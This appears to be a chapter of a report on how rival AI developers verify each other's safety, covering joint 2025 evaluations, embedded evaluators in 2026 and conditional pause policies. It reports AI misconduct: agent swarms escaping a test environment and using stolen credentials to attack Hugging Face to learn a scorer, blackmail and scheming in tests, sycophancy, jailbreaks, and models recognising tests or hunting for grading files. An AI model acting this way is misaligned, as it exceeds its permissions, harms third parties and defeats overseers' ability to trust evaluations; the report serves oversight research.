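Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Some models advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few turns later. This was most common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

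Anthropic also placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone. After the researchers adapted the situations for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 blackmailed someone in 9 percent of trials and o4-mini in 1 percent. Bowman and colleagues think such tests are best used to show that a model can behave this way, and advise against using them to rank models.

Overall, Anthropic's researchers judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as their own models, although o4-mini did worse on several measures, including misuse. But this ranking depended partly on the auditing tool. When a different automated auditor carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, o3 was no better than the Claude models.

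### OpenAI's findings

Several of OpenAI's tests concerned the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions. The developer's rules come first, then those of the business building a product on the model, then the user's requests. In one test, users tried to trick a model into revealing a secret password. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. When users tried to talk the models out of their standing instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

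To test jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Putting a question in the past tense worked best against Claude. For example, both Claude models explained which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective "in the past", with a warning that the information was for education.

OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher than Claude on this test. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from errors by its automatic grader. In one question, a landlord wanted to hide his discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 told him to apply the same criteria to every applicant and keep records of his decisions, and the grader marked this as a failure.

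The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time when asked factual questions without web access. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but they also produced more hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). On one set of short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

In a case like this, which model looks better depends on the scoring rule. In an invented example, a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions, getting 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bold one answers all 100, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *w* points, the cautious model scores 15(1 − *w*) and the bold one 50(1 − *w*). The bold model scores higher when *w* is below 1, and the cautious one when *w* is above 1. So if Alder and Birch disagreed about how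 bad a wrong answer is, each could honestly claim to have the better model.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. It ran each model through 13 scenarios, 100 times per scenario. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then found that using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models differed little overall. But a model that never schemes in 100 runs could still have a true scheming rate as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, which may have led them to behave better.

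### When a competitor chooses the tests

A competitor knows what can go wrong with such models and has its own reasons to look for problems. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic tested areas OpenAI didn't usually cover, such as whistleblowing. But each company had developed its tests while working on its own models. Both admitted that this made comparisons unreliable, and the resulting biases favored a company's own models in some ways and its competitor's in others.

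| Difference in the tests | Which models it probably favoured |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reused prompts that its red-teamers had written to defeat its own models | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI developed most of its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI left out a kind of developer instruction that improves its models' scores, because Claude has no equivalent | Anthropic's |
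| OpenAI's grader often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's sabotage test did not keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic had models use software tools through a text format designed for Claude | Unclear |

The sabotage test measured how well a model could carry out a harmful task without another model noticing. Claude succeeded more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their setup, which made it harder for OpenAI's reasoning models to do the work at all. The text format for tools may also have made OpenAI's models look less dangerous, because a model can't do harm with a tool it fails to use. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the format in about 6 percent of all conversations.

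Alder could exploit such differences to make Birch look bad, or the two could go easy on each other because each knows that the other is about to publish. The 2025 reports contain some evidence against both suspicions. Bowman and colleagues reported serious failures by GPT-4.1 but rated o3 at least equal to Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported Claude's jailbreak failures, but also that its own grader had treated Claude unfairly. A company gains little by praising a competitor, so these admissions are more convincing than the criticism. Still, each company chose its own tests, and readers could not know which others it might have run.

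Publishing the results also made them useful to people outside the two companies. If the companies had only shared them privately, Anthropic would have known about GPT-4.1's willingness to help with terrorism, but the businesses building products on the model would not.

### What a rival could conclude

The exercise tested only finished models. Neither company examined how the other trained its models, what it used privately, or whether its managers acted on bad test results.

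The tests also came too late to affect the decision to release the models, because all six were on the market before the exercise began. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found less misuse and sycophancy than in Opus 4. A report like this could therefore help Alder judge only how careful Birch will be with its next model.

Any customer could have done much of the testing by sending similar questions through the same API. The partnership added relaxed filters, expert testers and a chance for the companies to correct each other before publication. Neither company had to reveal much that its customers could not already see, which may be why they were able to agree.

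It is also hard to tell whether the results made either company more careful. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched problems it was already working on, and presented GPT-5's improvements as the result of its own research. Both companies might have made the same changes without the exercise. Even accurate results might not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in 2026 that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific test settings.

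### The quarrel over access and a possible second round

The companies remained commercial rivals during the partnership. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, nevertheless hoped that such tests would become regular. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, also wanted cooperation on safety to continue despite the competition.

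In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues were less enthusiastic about repeating the exercise. They expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because such tests take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers, though a developer could then train its models to pass. OpenAI suggested standardising the tools for such tests, and thought government institutes in the United States and Britain could be particularly helpful.

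In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a second round. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* summarises the terms, as described by one person with direct knowledge of the talks. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. Unreleased models were excluded, so the second round, like the first, would have come too late to influence a release.

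Accounts conflict about what happened to the deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a legally binding agreement still under negotiation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned it for unknown reasons, but its source was a podcast's summary of the reporting. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement.

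Ehsan describes two reasons why a company might back out. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A rival that sends a model thousands of questions for safety tests could train its own model on the answers, which may explain the promise not to keep data. The other is legal liability. If Alder warns Birch in writing that Birch's model is dangerous and Birch releases it anyway, anyone harmed by the model could use the warning in court. That would give Birch a strong reason to heed the warning, but also a reason to refuse the test.

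La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported Musk's proposal that his company xAI and its rivals OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test each other's models before release. He compared it to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. Testing before release would fix the worst timing flaw of the 2025 exercise, which covered models that were already public, but Musk acknowledged that xAI's rivals had not accepted the idea. There is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI has joined an exchange like the one in 2025.

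### What rivals share privately

Much less is public about the safety information that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave each other in 2025 and 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary by aicentral, claims that the three companies share testing protocols and publicly commit to common release thresholds for models. That would be much closer cooperation than OpenAI or Anthropic described in 2025, and the claim needs better evidence than a commentary.

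The commentary is more useful on the antitrust risk of cooperating. In December 2024, American authorities withdrew their guidelines on which kinds of collaboration between competitors were unlikely to cause legal trouble. They asked for comments on replacement guidelines in 2026, but according to aicentral, they had not issued any after the comment period closed in May. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can cooperate on safety standards. Alder and Birch would face the same uncertainty if they wanted to exchange test results regularly.

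Late in 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four independent evaluators examine material it had not shown Anthropic in the 2025 exercise, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that built the models.

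## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2026

All the models that OpenAI and Anthropic tested for each other in 2025 were already on sale. OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 involved a model that was not yet on sale. In July, OpenAI was testing a swarm of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves for long periods, when the swarm broke into another company's servers. By mid-September the heads of several AI companies were calling for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors.

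An assessor working at Birch could see how Birch trains its models and what its managers do when a test goes badly. For Alder, this could fill the largest gap in the 2025 tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

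OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

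Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators at first had two days at OpenAI, then were invited back twice, for six days in total. If each had read one message a minute for eight hours on all six days, together they would have read 8,640 of the 70,000 messages and files, or about 12 percent. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

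Outsiders learned a good deal even from this hurried inquiry. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited them with revealing the scale of the incident. But they came in only after the victim had noticed and disclosed the break-in. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has examined that figure yet. If it is even roughly right, most of the incidents had no outside victim who publicized them.

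### Why tests of the final version come too late

Six days before the attack began, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, had called for outsiders to examine how developers train their models. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model could pass a test of its final version only if it chose well when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the same model might be clumsier or easier to read, so an assessor with access to checkpoints from that stage might catch it. Apollo was very uncertain whether this would happen, and said that nobody had yet seen such a model emerge in ordinary use.

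Apollo describes three kinds of examination, each of which reveals more than a test of the finished model:

- **Tests of checkpoints.** The developer can run an assessor's tests on its own checkpoints and return the results. The assessor learns more by questioning the checkpoints directly, because surprising answers can then lead to new questions.
- **Inspection of the training data.** The assessor looks at the examples, tasks and rewards the model learned from, to find out whether training rewarded scheming.
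- **Review of decisions.** The developer records what it noticed during training and what it changed as a result.

Birch's records of its decisions might interest Alder most. Suppose Birch's engineers find alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it twenty times may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do, and a test of the final version would show nothing wrong. Apollo thinks developers have an incentive to play down how often they make such corrections, and that they would need outsiders to verify any promise to limit them.

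Testing the final version holds up the release, which is why Alder was tempted to skip its three months of testing. An assessor who follows the training can work while it is going on, and Apollo expects no delay. However, this exposes more of the company's secrets. Some of Birch's secrets, such as its training data, are valuable only in bulk, and Birch can protect them by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves. Others, such as the trick that makes its training method work, can be explained in a sentence. Once an assessor knows one of these, Birch has little protection except a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints.

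*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that assessors also need to keep their test questions private, which is harder if the tests run on Birch's computers.

After the summer, Apollo Research sharpened its argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper maintains that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons such tests fall short. A model can do severe damage while a company uses it internally, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

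The point about timing is hard to dispute, since an outsider who tests a model just before its release cannot prevent an accident that happens earlier. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's own employees, who had full access, did not trace it to their agents until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. An outsider with the same access might have warned beforehand that the isolation was weak, or might have missed the weakness, as the employees did. Apollo also has an interest in the matter because it does this kind of work.

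OpenAI's own experience gives some support to the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had monitored a new model during limited internal use and seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. The model could work unaided for very long periods, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then let employees use the model again. An outsider who had only OpenAI's earlier tests would presumably have approved the model.

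The evidence that models recognise tests has also grown. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, puts this awareness at 1 to 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent in some experimental models. These are different kinds of model, so the figures don't show a steady trend. Some of the models searched for the file that would grade them. The models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers strengthened it. A good test result means less if the model would have behaved worse unobserved. Apollo Research (2026) concluded in May that assessors need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that the models of 2026 were not gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

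Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage heads. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside testers were already doing. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The results could then be strong enough to support an international treaty. If Birch announced that it had passed an audit at the lowest level, Alder would know that this was only weak evidence of safety.

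METR moved in this direction with its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot published in May 2026, which included a questionnaire about key safety claims and so asked about the company as well as the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, OpenAI gave it updated answers and access to the model's unedited reasoning, according to METR (2026). But METR still used the model through an API, and OpenAI's answers would still need to be checked.

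### Promises in September

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, in the same essay in which he called for slower AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Within days, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an industry group for evaluators. The letter welcomed statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and then listed what would make embedded evaluation credible:

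- Evaluators are independent and have the final say over what they write. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and on a few grounds, such as security and privacy.
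- The company cannot retaliate against an unflattering finding, and funding continues after one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including frank private conversations with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first of these conditions, since it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Many of the people who signed the letter also have an interest in the outcome, because they run or work for organisations that hope to do these evaluations and would benefit from more access and secure funding. That does not make the conditions unreasonable, since most of them address faults that had already appeared in practice.

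At the White House on 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The companies also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. The outside assessor need only be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR quotes the text, so someone who never entered a company's offices could qualify.

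A day later, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that assessors try to prove a developer's safety claims true or false and report the results publicly. This applies the approach of the 2020 report on verifiable claims to a company's training and internal use of its models. Apollo welcomed the September promises but warned that they might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence the company's decisions.

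### Three dismissals in October

Assessors depend on employees who know where the problems are. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

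All three researchers believed that OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking any of the company's intellectual property.

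OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

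Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record, because OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak may have had the job of talking to METR and still have told METR something OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI signed with METR the following month, so the outright break Korbak feared did not happen.

The dismissals could make assessments less informative, whichever side is right. Suppose one of Birch's engineers knows that a monitor has been failing for weeks. She has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs after dealings with outside assessors, and she doesn't know what they did wrong. She may say nothing, even if Birch would never have punished her. The three researchers warned in their letter of this effect on their former colleagues.

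### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes what each will do and gives rules on matters such as settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results.

Apollo's part is the closest to an assurance case. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI working on four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the announcement: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Any of these could turn out to be false, and none is about a product that customers can already examine.

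METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test how well OpenAI's monitors work. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check how models behave after their main training.

Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse what goes on inside models during training to help find and fix faults. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Alder should not count it as an audit.

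The table compares these terms with what company leaders promised and evaluators asked for in September.

| Term | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Altman promised "employee-like access" | Some of the models, code, data and monitoring records that OpenAI's researchers use, and conversations with approved staff |
| Scope | Training, evaluation and deployment, as Apollo Research summed up the companies' promises | A separate task for each assessor, with METR's first assessment limited to one training run |
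| Duration | Amodei proposed continuous access | Six people for four months in Apollo's case |
| Payment | The AI Evaluator Forum wanted no payment that depends on findings, and funding that survives bad ones | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products; OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Control over publication | The Forum wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, with brief redactions on a few grounds | Apollo writes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |

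Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, says the team will see relevant code and data, training-run results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints it can question. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

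Critics focused on the assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered it absurd to compare this access with an employee's. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

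Mother Jones added that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team, and that it gives each assessor different terms. The magazine also found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the important safety claims. This argument has some merit, because an assessor with a definite claim to test may not need to read every message in the company, and any secret an outsider learns might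 reach a rival. An approved list also lets engineers know which conversations are safe, which the three dismissed researchers apparently could not tell.

But the list gives OpenAI control over the evidence it is least able to predict. If Birch's engineer with the failing monitor is not on the list, the assessor may never think to ask about monitors, and the engineer cannot raise the problem without Birch finding out. Talking to staff and reading internal messages are how an assessor learns about problems that nobody put in the contract.

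Mowshowitz's verdict seems fair. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to, but he thought the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge.

The agreements provide for much more work than the Hugging Face inquiry, in which three investigators had six days, or at most 18 person-days. Six people working for four months provide about 500. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation, which is about right. On AVERI's scale it ranks well above a short test through an API but far below continuous checking that could withstand deception, because the team leaves after four months and speaks only to people the company has chosen.

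The assessors accepted these limits knowingly. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the Forum's letter in September, in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work with only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. It may have judged that some access was better than none. A company can expect most assessors to judge the same way if it can choose among several or do without any.

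### Other companies and the law

The other frontier developers have given Alder less information. Anthropic was the first to name an embedded evaluator, but NPR found that neither Anthropic's press release nor Accenture's addressed the possible conflict of interest. Hassabis and Musk spoke in favour of embedded evaluators in September. Google, Meta and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, have signed the Accord, which commits them to some kind of outside auditor or evaluator but lets them decide how much to show.

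Companies in a race can rely on a shared promise only as far as they can check the least visible company. If OpenAI can prove that it takes care and Meta cannot, OpenAI's managers still have to guess about Meta. Apollo argues that assessors who work at several companies can spread the cost of learning how to examine a training run, and can tell what is normal, but only if outside assessment becomes standard practice.

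Laws could make outside evaluation standard, though few require it. The European Union's AI Act recommends it without requiring it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could become important if there are too few evaluators.

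In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 deal with the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence if sued over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency.

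SB 813 resembles the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019, but its legal defence would give developers even more reason to look for a lenient overseer. An annual audit that Birch could not refuse would change the bargaining more, though Birch could still argue with its auditor about access. A yearly report would also be slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

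### What a rival learns from an edited report

Alder will see only what the assessors publish, and the assessed company has some control over that. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Readers cannot tell from the report whether METR left out anything important to get that approval.

Apollo has obtained better terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding for being unflattering. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

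An example with invented numbers shows why the right to report a refusal is valuable. Imagine 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, with an assessor in each. The assessors find a serious problem at 80 of the careless companies and, by mistake or bad luck, at 10 of the careful ones. If they can publish everything, 90 careful and 20 careless companies get a clean report. Alder can be 82 percent sure that a company with a clean report is careful. That is enough for Alder to take care itself, since it needed to be two thirds sure in the assurance game.

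If companies can block half of the bad findings and nobody may disclose this, 95 careful and 60 careless companies get clean-looking reports. Alder's confidence that a company with such a report is careful falls to 61 percent, so Alder cuts corners, even though the assessors did the same work.

Finally, suppose the assessors disclose every refusal, and companies also refuse to confirm something harmless in 30 percent of the clean reports, to protect real secrets. That leaves 63 careful and 14 careless companies with a clean report and no refusals, so Alder can again be 82 percent sure that any one of them is careful. If there was a refusal, Alder can be only 41 percent sure. A refusal is weak evidence that a company is careless, but not proof. This gives a careful company that wants its rivals' trust a reason to refuse as little as possible.

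The calculation assumes that the assessors can find the problems. If the approved list keeps them away from the engineer with the failing monitor, they have no refusal to report. Disclosure also doesn't help with evidence that OpenAI removes. OpenAI itself has advised readers of an evaluation report to look not only at the result but also for a statement of the claim the evaluators tested and the available evidence that the result is valid. When that evidence is confidential, Alder has to rely on Apollo's judgment, which is still better than relying on Birch's.

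Alder would also have to read the claims closely. A finding that no model attempted subversion in the largest training run would not cover the second largest, or show that Birch's managers will listen the next time an assessor objects. If an assessment takes four months, followed by a period for redactions, Birch may also have released the model before the process ends.

Some of what Birch removes might be better left out anyway. If Alder read a detailed account of Birch's largest training run, it would learn how strong Birch's next model is likely to be, which could make a close race more dangerous.

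## Conditional restraint and calls to slow down together, 2025 and 2026

If developers cut corners mainly because they distrust each other, better information about a rival should change what they do. Two companies have written policies on how a rival's conduct could change their own. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Later in 2026 both companies paused some of their work anyway, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down. These policies and decisions are the best available evidence on whether verification would matter to real companies.

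### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Under one clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires against a type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards against it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The reasoning is that once criminals can get a dangerous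 system elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own system prevent less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that promise because of what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s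 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also identifies the collective action problem as the company's main justification.

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| What Anthropic would have to believe | What it promises to do |
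|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
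| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a rival is close behind and careless. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that the danger was greatest in this situation, where a leader with a close rival took few precautions. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent that leaves the decision to the company.

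Anthropic's own rules cover the case where it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but carries on partly because others would pose that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision and describe what it did to warn the public. If that reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

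Such an argument needs rules because every developer could make it truthfully. Suppose five similar developers each create an independent 2 percent chance of a disaster, for a combined risk of about 9.6 percent. If any one of them, such as Alder, stopped alone, the risk would fall only to about 7.8 percent. All five could carry on for that reason, although stopping together would remove the whole risk.

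### What the companies would have to find out

To use its clause, OpenAI would have to establish how capable a rival's released model is and how good its safeguards are. It could test much of this as a customer, as it did with Claude in 2025, but not how well the rival protects its model weights from theft or whether the rival's staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers will review other companies' releases and "any public evidence" of the safeguards on them, so they would rely partly on what the rival chose to publish.

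Mistakes in measuring a competitor's safeguards could be serious. Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt OpenAI's clause and both have safeguards that deserve a score of 90 out of 100, but each company's test scores the other's safeguards 10 points too low. Alder scores Birch at 80 and lowers its own safeguards to 81. Birch then scores Alder at 71 and lowers its own to 72. After each company makes one more cut, Alder is at 63 and Birch at 54, although each believed at every step that it was still the more careful of the two. With accurate tests, neither would have lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to stop this decline early, and its promise to announce any change would at least let the other company object.

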